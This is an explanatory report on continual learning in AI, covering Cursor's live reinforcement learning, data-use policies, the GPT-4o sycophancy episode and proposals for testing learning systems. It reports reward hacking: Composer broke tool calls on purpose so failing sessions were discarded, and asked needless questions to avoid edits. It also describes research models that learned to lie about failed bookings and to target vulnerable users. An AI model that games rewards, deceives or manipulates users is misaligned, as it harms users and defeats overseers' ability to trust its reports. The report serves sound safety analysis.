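The puzzle experiments are a more serious objection, because the agents' notes got worse the longer the agents worked. Better models may learn to revise their notes without spoiling them, and keeping the original records would limit the damage in the meantime. Neither would help with skills nobody can put into words, and advocates of notes mostly accept that improving those skills has to wait for the next model. Notes are already a better place than the weights for a firm's conventions, its customers' preferences and the location of its files, since these facts change often and belong to one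 employer. To give a model the judgement that comes from handling thousands of invoices, a developer still has to find a way to turn that experience into training.

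## How experience from users reaches a model's weights

For most models, experience from users takes months to reach the weights. The company behind the coding tool Cursor has cut this to a few hours for two of its models, the closest existing case to Steinhardt's projection.

### The ordinary route

Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes the first steps in this process for personal Claude accounts. The company may train on a chat or coding session if the user's settings allow it, if the user rated a reply with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or if the user joined a testing programme. It may also use conversations flagged for a safety review, for instance to train models for its safeguards team. Software removes the link to the user's ID and filters or obscures sensitive details. This protects privacy, but it can also remove details that would be useful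 for training, such as the supplier's name and the amounts in a conversation about an invoice.

A developer can use the remaining data in several ways. When the bookkeeper explained that a German supplier's full stops separate thousands, the developer could add that conversation to the training text, pair the original invoice with the corrected entry as a worked example, or treat the complaint as a low reward for the first answer. An engineer could also notice that the model often misreads foreign invoices and build a practice environment for them. The model would probably learn the most from this last option, because one complaint can lead to thousands of practice invoices, but those invoices would be invented rather than taken from users.

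Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows training on them, and for 30 days otherwise, according to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*. If a user later turns the training setting off, their chats are left out of future training runs, but runs already under way and models already trained are not changed, according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*

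### How long an update takes

Release dates give a rough idea of the delay.

| Release | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 84 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 69 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July | – |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August | 35 |

The first date is when Anthropic's storage rules for the new models took effect, according to TechFeed's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. The date for Fable 5.1 is from The Stack's coverage of its launch, and the date for Fable 5.2 is from Epoch AI's newsletter. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI), makes the Grok models. Their dates are from Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

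Suppose a company releases a version every T days and stops collecting data L days before each release. A conversation from the last day of collection waits L days to have any effect, and one from just after the previous cut-off waits L + T, so

average delay = L + T/2

Claude Opus 5 was released on 24 July with knowledge up to May, so L is roughly 54 to 84 days. With a T of about 77 days for the Fable models, the average delay is three to four months.

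SpaceXAI may be faster. According to AIxploria's *Grok V9-Medium*, Musk announced on 25 May that a model trained partly on Cursor data had finished its main training. If that model became Grok 4.5, it was released 44 days later. With a release every 35 days, the average delay between a user's session and the release of a model trained on it would be about two months. The true delay is longer, because the company must have collected the data before the main training ended.

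Both estimates assume that every release is trained on new conversations. But a minor version may only add more reinforcement learning to an older base model, in which case users' experience doesn't reach the weights until the next base model. The knowledge cutoff is also an imperfect guide, because a developer may stop collecting chats earlier or later than it stops collecting web pages.

### Who may pool what

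Anthropic and OpenAI both treat personal accounts differently from business ones, and Cursor's rules depend on a privacy setting.

| Service | May the developer train on the content? |
|---|---|
| Claude Free, Pro and Max, including Claude Code on those accounts | Yes, unless the user switches it off |
| Claude for Work and Anthropic's API | No, unless the customer opts in |
| Personal ChatGPT accounts | Yes, unless the user opts out |
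| OpenAI's API | Not by default |
| Cursor with Privacy Mode off | Yes |
| Cursor with Privacy Mode on | No |

Anthropic used to train on personal chats only if users had switched the setting on. In September 2025, it began training on them unless users switched the setting off (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Its business terms, as quoted by the contract tracker ConductAtlas, bar it from training on customers' content. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let a business waive this by joining a Development Partner Program. The entry for OpenAI's API (the connection through which other companies' software uses its models) follows Terms.Law's comparison of developers' contracts.

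Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* allows the company to store and train on code, prompts and editing actions when Privacy Mode is off. Teams start with Privacy Mode on, and according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*, an administrator can stop members from switching it off. Some competitors promise more, such as the code editor Zed, whose contract bars it and its AI providers from training on a customer's data unless the customer opts in.

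These rules affect what a model can learn from its users. A freelance bookkeeper's corrections to Claude may all be used for training if she has a Pro account, but the same corrections from an accounts department using Claude for Work are not. Students, hobbyists and the self-employed are therefore likely to be overrepresented in the training data from users. Insurers, hospitals and law firms are mostly missing, although much of what new employees have to learn on the job exists only inside such organisations.

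Firms have good reasons not to let developers train on their files. The files often concern clients, patients or staff who never agreed to this use. When Anthropic serves a business, it processes personal data on the customer's behalf, and the customer remains responsible for that data. A firm that allowed training would also improve a model its competitors use, and it could not withdraw its files from weights already trained on them.

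A dispute over storage shows how cautious businesses are with their data. From 9 June, Anthropic required customers to let it keep prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, for safety purposes. It dropped the requirement less than three months later, and customers can now keep the records in their own cloud storage. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, the change matters most to companies under strict rules on data protection and sovereignty. A company that won't let a developer hold its prompts for a month to check for misuse is unlikely to let it train on them.

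Public bodies draw the same line. Defra's *Cursor*, guidance from Britain's environment department, advises against using Cursor's data-sharing mode for any government work.

Customers also have to trust that a developer will follow its own rules. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that Cursor engineers found a potential problem in the weeks before SpaceX introduced an agent called Grok Bot in August. The headline describes an investigation and doesn't establish that the data reached SpaceX. Later that month, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor because it wasn't confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. A transcript from a coding tool can contain one company's code, another's prompts and a third's model outputs,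 and each company may have a say in what happens to the transcript.

### Cursor Tab

SpaceX has since bought Cursor. According to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026), Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November but kept the harness that made it popular. The experiments below predate the new name.

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit. It runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and if it offers a suggestion, the programmer can accept it by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that it handles over 400 million requests a day. Programmers know what they were trying to write, and their responses give the company immediate feedback on each suggestion at no extra cost.

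The team wanted fewer unwelcome suggestions. GitHub Copilot, a competing tool, had reportedly used a separate small model that looked at 11 features of the situation, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the last suggestion. It blocked any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to hold back, using these rewards:

| What happens | Reward |
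|---|---|
| The user accepts the suggestion | 0.75 |
| The user rejects it | −0.25 |
| Tab shows nothing | 0 |

If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, so Tab should show it. At a 10% chance, the expected reward is -0.15, so Tab should show nothing. The break-even point is 25%, and the company can move it by changing the rewards. The real formula also accounts for the length of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code. The model only has to learn when showing a suggestion tends to earn a positive reward, so nobody has to tell it how to estimate the chance of acceptance.

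The updates use a policy gradient, a standard method in reinforcement learning:

gradient of expected reward = average of [R × ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the action Tab took, R is the reward, and π(a | s) is the probability Tab assigned to that action. Each update makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely. The average is correct only for actions from the version of the model being updated. After each update, the company therefore has to release the new version and collect new data on how users respond to it.

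Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect data for the next step. At 400 million requests a day, Tab handles 25 to 33 million in that time, though some don't lead to a suggestion and some come from users who don't share their data.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both changes are relative to the old model, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, the new one would make 79, and users would accept about 30 and reject 49 instead of 70. Almost all of the gain therefore came from leaving out suggestions that people didn't want. That is valuable in a tool that interrupts people all day, but the figures give little evidence that Tab learned to write code it could not write before.

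### Composer

Composer is a much larger model that works as an agent. It reads files, runs commands and edits code in response to a request. In March 2026 Cursor described how it had applied the same approach there, in Jackson, Trapani and colleagues' *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. One cycle goes as follows:

1. Users work with the current checkpoint, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions.
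2. Software turns their reactions into rewards.
3. The company computes an update and changes the weights.
4. It runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench.
5. If nothing has become significantly worse, the checkpoint goes to users.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Composer can change several times a day. Steinhardt described this arrangement, though the amount of experience is still well below his projection. A billion tokens is 3.8 human-equivalent years, so if each cycle used five billion, Composer would get through about 90 years of experience a day, compared with the projected 2,500.

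Distributing the new weights is manageable. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies some of the computing infrastructure, describes the method developed for training Composer 2 across several data centres. The full model takes up about a terabyte, but one training step leaves many of the weights unchanged, so sending only the differences can make the transfer about 20 times smaller. The transfer usually takes less than a minute. Cursor uses the same system for its live updates.

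The company compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. Code that the agent wrote was 2.28% more likely to stay in the project, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and replies came 10.3% faster. Cursor doesn't give the starting rates or the number of updates behind these changes. Changes this large can't be typical of a single update, because dissatisfied messages would then have halved within 22 checkpoints, which is less than five days.

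### Two ways Composer gamed its rewards

Composer also found ways to earn better rewards without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded sessions with incorrectly formatted tool calls, since they looked like useless data. Composer learned to make these calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, so that the session would be discarded.

This trick raises the model's average reward on tasks it will probably fail. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model has a 20% chance of succeeding. An honest attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while a session that the software throws away earns 0. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping these sessions and counting the broken calls as failures.

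The second trick was harder to spot because it resembled good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so the model could avoid a penalty by making none. It learned to ask the user a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Some of those questions were presumably worth asking, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many. Without a change, the model would have edited less and less. Engineers noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

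Tab also gets a reward of zero for doing nothing. This is deliberate, because an autocomplete tool should often stay silent. But an agent asked to fix a bug should usually fix it, and the same zero lets it avoid a penalty by doing nothing. A reward that works in one product can therefore fail in another, even when the same company runs both.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch in live training than in simulation, where cheating only produces a higher score. Real users complain when their code doesn't work, so each trick serves as a bug report. This depends on users noticing that something is wrong. A programmer will notice an agent that never edits anything, but may not notice code that runs today and fails in a year.

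### Why so much data bought so little

A change of two or three per cent seems small for billions of tokens. One reason is that most of those tokens come with no feedback. A session may contain fifty steps and end with a single sign of whether the user was pleased, and training has to assign credit among the steps.

That sign is also hard to interpret. Suppose one programmer asks Composer to rename a variable and is satisfied, while another asks it to redesign a payment system and isn't. The difference mainly reflects the difficulty of the requests. In simulated training, the model can attempt the payment system 16 or even 128 times. If three attempts work, comparing them with the failures shows why they worked. A real user makes the request once and sees one attempt. Each live update therefore needs a very large batch to average out this noise, so the extra tokens don't produce more updates.

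Live training also makes far fewer updates. A step of Composer 2's simulated training took five to fifteen minutes, which allows 96 to 288 steps a day, while live training's five-hour cycle allows about five. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that live training was "pretty inefficient" because Cursor insists on data from the current checkpoint, so its training chips sit idle while users generate that data.

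Users also limit experimentation, because a paying customer who gets a strange result may leave. When a simulated agent tries something strange and fails, only computing time is lost. Cassano points out that a model has to be good before anyone will use it enough to supply feedback, so live training starts after other methods have made the easier improvements. Dzhulgakov called it the "cherry on top", and Cassano hopes it will eventually make a large contribution.

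Both measures depend partly on things the model can't control. A programmer may delete good code because the plan changed, or send an annoyed message about a fault that was there all along, so even a perfect agent would not score perfectly on either one.

Programmers are much harder to simulate than their computers, which software can reproduce quite accurately. Cassano adds that models sometimes recognise a simulated environment and behave differently in it. Training on feedback from real users avoids these problems, so even a small gain from it may be one that simulation could not have produced. Cursor hasn't published a comparison of live and simulated training with the same computing power, which would settle the question.

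These reasons suggest that the small gain reflects the quality of the feedback more than the value of pooling. Pooling should work better in jobs where feedback is clear and quick, though few office jobs provide a signal as clear as a press of the Tab key.

### What later versions learned from

Published accounts attribute most of the progress in Cursor's later models to changes other than live updates, which suggests that the gains from those updates did not keep compounding. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* (2026), from the newsletter The Batch, describes two changes in the training of Composer 2.5. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, mainly to provide harder practice. It also gave the model written feedback during reinforcement learning. For example, after an invalid tool call, the software added a hint about the available tools to the context, and the model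 then trained on the better answer that followed. This feedback gives the model something specific to change, while a reward only indicates that something went wrong.

Cursor and SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 together, and user data had a larger role in it, though in a different form. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training material included trillions of tokens of Cursor data showing how programmers work and how agents interact with code and software tools. Each trillion tokens is about 3,800 human-equivalent years. The model learned from this data in bulk, alongside research papers and other material, and users benefited only when the finished model was released.

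The same announcement describes a source of improvement other than user data. Engineers specified difficult problems and how to check the solutions, and large groups of agents built and tested a practice environment for each problem. Some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. Cursor published no results for a version trained without the user data, so outsiders can't tell how much each source contributed.

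Training data from real work can also include test answers by accident. Grok 4.5's training data included an old copy of Cursor's own code, which gave the model an unfair advantage on CursorBench. The company has removed that copy from the data for future models.

Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* attributes the model's gains to a larger base model and longer reinforcement learning, weighted towards problems that take many hours. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long command-line tasks, Grok 4.7 scored 37.6%, up from 20.3% for Grok 4.6, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 57.9%. Claude Fable 5.1 also beat Grok 4.7 by 51.8% to 46.3% on CursorBench 4.0, where data from Cursor's users ought to help most. The models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of user data, but a large store of it evidently doesn't guarantee a lead, even in the product it came from.

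### Other frequent updates

xAI made the boldest claim to learn from its users while Grok 4.20 was in public testing. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* reports that the model had a "Rapid Learning Architecture" that improved it every week on the basis of real use. The test began on 17 February 2026, and a second version followed on 3 March with five improvements, including a fix for what xAI called "capability hallucination". Aigazine describes a weekly cycle of releasing the model, collecting data and learning from it.

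Neither account explains whether the weekly changes came from gradient updates on users' conversations, from edits to the harness or from ordinary engineering. There is also no measured gain to compare with Cursor's. Aigazine also mentions a good result in a trading competition, but that result predates the public test, so it can't be evidence for the weekly updates. By the summer, the company was releasing numbered versions five weeks apart. The claim may be true, but for now it adds little to the evidence.

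Fireworks helps many other companies adapt models through reinforcement learning. Dzhulgakov thinks a company with its own product should train its model against that product, because that is where the model will be used. In most of these projects, the model probably trains in a copy of the product, with no customers involved. This avoids the problem of consent but loses feedback that only real users can provide.

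Jackson and colleagues at Cursor are exploring ways to tailor Composer to a single organisation or type of work, a version of live training that might suit businesses better. A firm might accept training on its data if only its own copies of the model shared what was learned, since its competitors would gain nothing. But each firm would have far less data than Cursor's whole user base provides. Composer needed many sessions for a small gain, so a firm of fifty people would need a method that learns much more from each session.

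The five-hour cycle may also get longer. Users usually judge Composer's suggested edits within an hour, but they will look at results less often as agents take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be clearer, because users will be judging finished work. It will also be scarcer, and Cassano expects Cursor will eventually have to allow more time between updates.

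## What goes wrong when a deployed model keeps learning

A model that trains on its users' reactions learns to please them, which doesn't always help them. Composer earned better rewards by making broken tool calls and asking needless questions, without doing better work. Steinhardt's worry about manipulation is a more serious version of this problem. Con artists become good at deceiving people by practising on hundreds of victims, and a million copies of a model would together gain more than a lifetime's practice every hour. Steinhardt reasoned that such a model might become very good at manipulating people in conversation or swaying the public with news articles.

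The warning holds only if training rewards the replies that influenced people, because a frozen model doesn't learn from its conversations. A developer could set up such a reward by accident, for example by using thumbs-up ratings. Training would then reinforce any reply that gets a thumbs-up, whether it solved the user's problem, flattered the user or hid a mistake.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). (Sycophancy is the usual term for a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.)

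OpenAI trains such updates with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

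A small example shows how that can happen. Suppose a user shares a poor business plan, and the total reward for a reply is

reward = main score + λ × approval

For example, an honest reply might have a main score of 0.9 and an approval score of 0.3, while a flattering one has 0.6 and 0.9. If λ, the weight on approval, is 0.4, the honest reply totals 1.02 and the flattering one 0.96. If λ is 0.6, the flattering reply totals 1.14 and the honest one 1.08. OpenAI hasn't published the reward weights it used, but near such a threshold, a modest change in weight can reverse which behaviour the training favours.

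OpenAI's pre-launch tests missed the problem. The model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small user trial also went well, but it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new reward had trained the model to get. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

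OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good, and to announce even subtle updates. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is much harder to measure, since a person who follows bad advice may not find out that it was bad for months.

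The episode supports part of Steinhardt's warning. Training on users' reactions probably helped make the model better at pleasing people, and the change reached a service with 500 million weekly users. But nothing suggests that the model was steering them towards a goal of its own, and its obvious flattery was much less skilful than a con artist's.

### Simulated users who reward harm

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), published five months before the GPT-4o update, reported an experiment that produced much worse behaviour. The researchers trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the model talked to these users, the software kept the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, and training made replies like the well-rated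 ones more likely. The next round used the updated model.

| Situation | What tended to earn a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Supporting a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the error | To lie that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | The user trying it and enjoying it at first | To leave out the dangers |
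| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The original model had gone through safety training and rarely behaved this way, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

At first, every simulated user gave ratings that a model could exploit. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy conversations more realistic by making only some users exploitable. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to recognise them from their background details and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even when those details didn't describe the exploitable users as gullible.

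If a model treats 98% of people well, a tester who samples conversations at random will mostly see good behaviour. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this model and the original. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to change the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some situations. In the booking task, though, the model being trained stopped lying about the error and learned to discourage the trip instead, which is harder to detect.

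Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harmful behavior, so the results don't measure how often real people do. The conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges. But the experiment shows that a model can learn to identify a small group of susceptible people without being instructed to, and pooling what copies learn makes that easier. A human adviser with 50 clients would meet one such person on average, while a million copies with 50 users each would meet a million.

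### Evidence from real users

Meta later trained a model using the heart emojis that users can attach to replies from its Meta AI chatbot (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). The researchers trained a separate model to predict which replies would get a heart, and used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then tested three versions of the chatbot, each on at least a million live prompts.

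| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts per 1,000 replies | Replies containing "bye" per 1,000 | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 7 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 20 | −4% |
| 0.3 | 1.28 | 28 | −16% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to end conversations. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in every reply. Per 1,000 replies, it gained about 0.28 hearts, but 21 more replies contained "bye" and helpfulness fell sharply. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people may be most open to influence. Han and colleagues preferred the middle weight, which gained fewer hearts but reduced helpfulness much less.

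In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) checked 1.5 million conversations with Claude for the potential to distort users' beliefs, replace their own value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Severe potential for each kind of harm appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, while about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for these harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

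This supports the assumption behind the simulated users, that some people reward replies that may be bad for them. Anthropic may train on conversations that users have rated, so those ratings could influence future models unless the company corrects for them. But Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm and didn't test whether training on these ratings would make a model target vulnerable people. There is still no public evidence that a deployed model has learned skilled manipulation from its users.

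### One update for every copy

When a developer applies a bad update to shared weights, every copy learns the mistake at once, just as it would learn a new skill, whereas a bookkeeper with a bad habit may pass it on to a few juniors. The copies are also poor checks on one another, since they have all learned the same mistake.

Shared memory could spread goals as well as false facts. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third essay in the online series *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, relays an argument from the researcher Alex Mallen. A copy that came to value long-term influence would have a reason to pass that value on to later copies, while a copy without such a goal would have no particular reason to spread its values. In the essay's examples of models spreading a personality so far, people copied prompts from one chat to another or posted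 them online.

Hostile users could exploit the same route. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that a single user with no special access could plant false claims through prompts and votes. A model trained on that feedback then repeated the claims to other users. The main experiments used a model with 7 billion parameters, and a large developer's filters and far greater volume of feedback may offer more protection. But if training gives rare events the extra weight they need, it also gives more influence to anyone who can make a false claim look like a rare but important lesson.

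The same central control lets a developer correct every copy quickly, faster than any profession could retrain a million people. OpenAI had concluded by Sunday 27 April that GPT-4o was misbehaving. The company changed the system prompt that night, which reduced much of the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours.

Continual learning could make such repairs more thorough. When a copy handles a new situation badly, the developer could train the model on better behaviour within hours instead of relying on an instruction in the prompt. But according to the essay on safety and alignment, a method that teaches skills well may not teach good behaviour equally well.

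Fast correction also requires someone to notice the fault. Flattery was easy to notice, but a model that misled one user in fifty might go undetected for months. If a company updates its model every five hours and takes three days to find a fault, it has to go back about 14 versions and loses anything useful the model learned since. A central rollback also can't remove bad notes from customers' own files or undo changes to weights that customers control.

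### Why a test before release goes out of date

If a model's weights change after release, its test results describe an earlier version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months.

A model that keeps learning after deployment can get better at exploiting software weaknesses because security researchers discuss them with it for legitimate reasons. Other users object when it refuses a request, often because they need the answer for honest work. If the model trains on their satisfaction, it learns to give in. The few users who want to attack somebody's network are just as pleased when it helps them, so their ratings don't train it to refuse them.

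Meta's experiment provides some evidence for this. The model that predicted hearts sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely give them hearts. Filtering the training data made little difference, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias. Safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions trained to get more hearts.

Catastrophic forgetting can also affect safety training, because what the model learns from it is stored in the same weights as everything else. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote talk, points out that many current methods for evaluating and aligning models assume a single base model that doesn't change. Developers may leave dangerous material out of pretraining, but a model that keeps learning could pick it up later from its users.

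A company can retest a model after each update, as Cursor does with Composer. But automatic tests that fit into a five-hour cycle can't replace the weeks that outside experts may spend probing a model for dangerous abilities. Testing is harder if each customer's copy learns separately. Running a $10 test after daily updates to a million customers' copies would cost $10 million a day.

### Testing where a model is heading

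Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, propose to study how a system's behaviour changes over time. For a frozen model, the probability of an output y depends only on the input x. For a system that learns, it also depends on the system's current state z, which includes its context, stored notes and weights:

p(y | z, x)

A test at release covers only the system's starting state and not what it learns later. Their definition of continual learning includes systems that change only their context or notes, so this problem already affects agents with frozen weights and large memories.

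The proposal has two parts. Before release, testers would put the system in a sandbox, a controlled environment where it works with real or simulated users over many sessions and learns as it would in service. They would periodically pause the learning to test the system's abilities and tendencies, such as how often it refuses dangerous requests. Some runs would imitate ordinary use, and others would include deliberate attempts to corrupt the system. Together, the runs would show how its abilities and tendencies could change, and how easily.

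The second part is a forecasting tool trained on those runs. The tool would estimate how the system's behaviour will change, given its present state and upcoming work. If the forecast for a deployed copy looked bad or became too uncertain, the developer could pause the copy's learning or restore an earlier state.

Tests need to cover a wide range of behaviour because training can have side effects in unrelated areas. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a model that began to mention goblins more often after training rewarded it for a "nerdy" personality. More seriously, fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour has made models behave badly in many other situations.

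The sandbox would take a lot of computation. Suppose testers simulate 1,000 users for six months, with ten sessions per user each day, and test each resulting system weekly. They would need about 1.8 million sessions and 26,000 rounds of tests, compared with one round for a frozen model. They might have to start again for the next release. The simulation also has to be realistic, and Cursor's difficulty in simulating programmers suggests that this would be hard.

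Long forecasts might fail even with an accurate sandbox. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially, which is why weather forecasts fail beyond a certain range. If differences between two copies doubled every ten updates, a gap of 0.1% would grow about a thousandfold after 100 updates, or three weeks at Composer's update rate. A system may also have several stable patterns of behaviour, so even if a thousand runs end in a harmless pattern, another run could end in a harmful one. Nobody yet knows how much these problems affect language models. Pacchiardi and colleagues want to start measuring them on today's systems, and want developers to choose learning methods that keep behaviour predictable.

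The Oxford post makes a similar case and suggests rules that regulators could adopt. Developers would have to retest a model once it had changed by a set amount from the version that passed, and log what it had learned. They might also have to store safety behaviour in a part of the network that later learning can't change. Regulators would monitor the model continuously instead of approving it once. The post acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed, and that a model might learn to pass constant tests instead of becoming safer. The two proposals aren't independent. Pacchiardi and colleagues credit the post to Fazl Barez, who is also a co-author of their paper.

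Both proposals are most useful for systems that change too often, or in too many separate versions, to test each one. For a single model that a company updates centrally every week, it is simpler to test every version and release it only if it passes.

### Leaving continual learning out

Dario Amodei suggested a more drastic solution in February 2026, in *Anthropic's Chief on A.I.*, an episode of Interesting Times with Ross Douthat. Douthat asked whether millions of agents would keep the values they were trained to have. Amodei replied that fixed weights make this easier, because every agent is in effect the same person. He said that learning on the job would bring new problems, and that developers could perhaps make AI safer by leaving it out. He also doubts that AI needs continual learning, and raised the possibility of an international treaty against it. He said the idea at least didn't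 seem "dead on arrival", though he was sceptical that countries would agree.

The losses would depend on what the treaty covered. If it banned only changes to the weights during use, Cursor would lose its live updates, whose published gains have so far been small. Developers would also lose the chance of a model that gets better at a job between releases, including at skills nobody can write down. They could not quickly retrain a model to fix bad behaviour. They could still train each new release on what users had done with the last one. The losses would be much greater if the ban also covered notes, because an agent would have to relearn a firm's suppliers and conventions in every session.

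A treaty would also need to specify how often a company may release a new version. Each version of Composer has fixed weights while it is in use, but releasing a new one every few hours looks much like continual learning over a month. A minimum interval between releases, long enough for thorough testing, would be a clearer rule than a ban on learning.

The GPT-4o episode happened without continual learning. OpenAI trained the model on user feedback, tested it and then released it as an ordinary update. Fixed weights ensure that customers get the same model that testers examined, but they don't improve the training signal or help testers know what to look for.

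The essay on safety and alignment expects developers to release open models that learn without limits once the methods are widespread, and this competition would make it difficult for other companies to keep restricting how their own models learn. It suggests that a company might keep an unrestricted model for its own staff and a few trusted partners, and release fixed snapshots to everyone else as fast as it can test them. The company's staff would then be working with a model that had changed since its last test.

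## Whether missing on-the-job learning is the main bottleneck

Amodei expects developers to get most of what they want without continual learning, so he can consider leaving it out of AI. Patel has argued since June 2025 that its absence is the main reason companies haven't handed more work to AI. Sutskever agreed with Patel, according to Transformer, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that continual learning often comes first when researchers list what AI still lacks. If Patel is right, models that score higher on tests of skill will change most jobs only slightly until they can also learn on the job.

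### Patel's argument

Patel wrote for the Dwarkesh Podcast that by mid-2025 he had spent over a hundred hours building language model tools for his business, to tidy up automatic transcripts, choose clips to post and help him write essays. He rated the results five out of ten, even though these are short, self-contained text tasks that ought to suit a language model. It bothered him more that he couldn't coach the model to do better. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about the audience and his taste, without anyone designing exercises for them.

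His argument has four steps:

1. People are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise. Raw intelligence matters less.
2. A model loses what it learned from feedback when the session ends.
3. Prompts, longer context and custom training do not make up for this.
4. Models will therefore take over less work, and later, than their test scores suggest.

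Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, said that even if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, companies could collect enough data on each kind of office work to automate it within five years. Patel estimated in response that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared in that case.

An accurate test score can still mislead an employer, because a test on the first day doesn't measure how much a worker will improve. Suppose a new bookkeeper starts at four out of ten and gains a point a month until reaching nine, while a model scores seven on its first day and stays there. The model is three points ahead on the first day. After three months they are level, and after five the bookkeeper is two points ahead and likely to stay in the job for years.

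Models still improve, though, because developers keep releasing better ones. In the February 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel rated models at perhaps seven out of ten for choosing clips, though he was still hiring people for the work. His casual ratings suggest a gain of two points in eight months without any learning on the job.

### How much work depends on experience

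Greenblatt agreed with Patel that learning on the job is very useful, and doubted that AI could automate most white-collar work without further progress. But he thought general confusion and poor skills as agents held models back more than a lack of experience did on most useful tasks. In mid-2025, for example, software agents could not match a person who had three hours for a job.

The record since then supports him, at least in software. Models now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, even though their weights are still frozen while they work. Developers could fix most of what stopped models in 2025 by training better ones. As they fix such problems, a lack of local experience may account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

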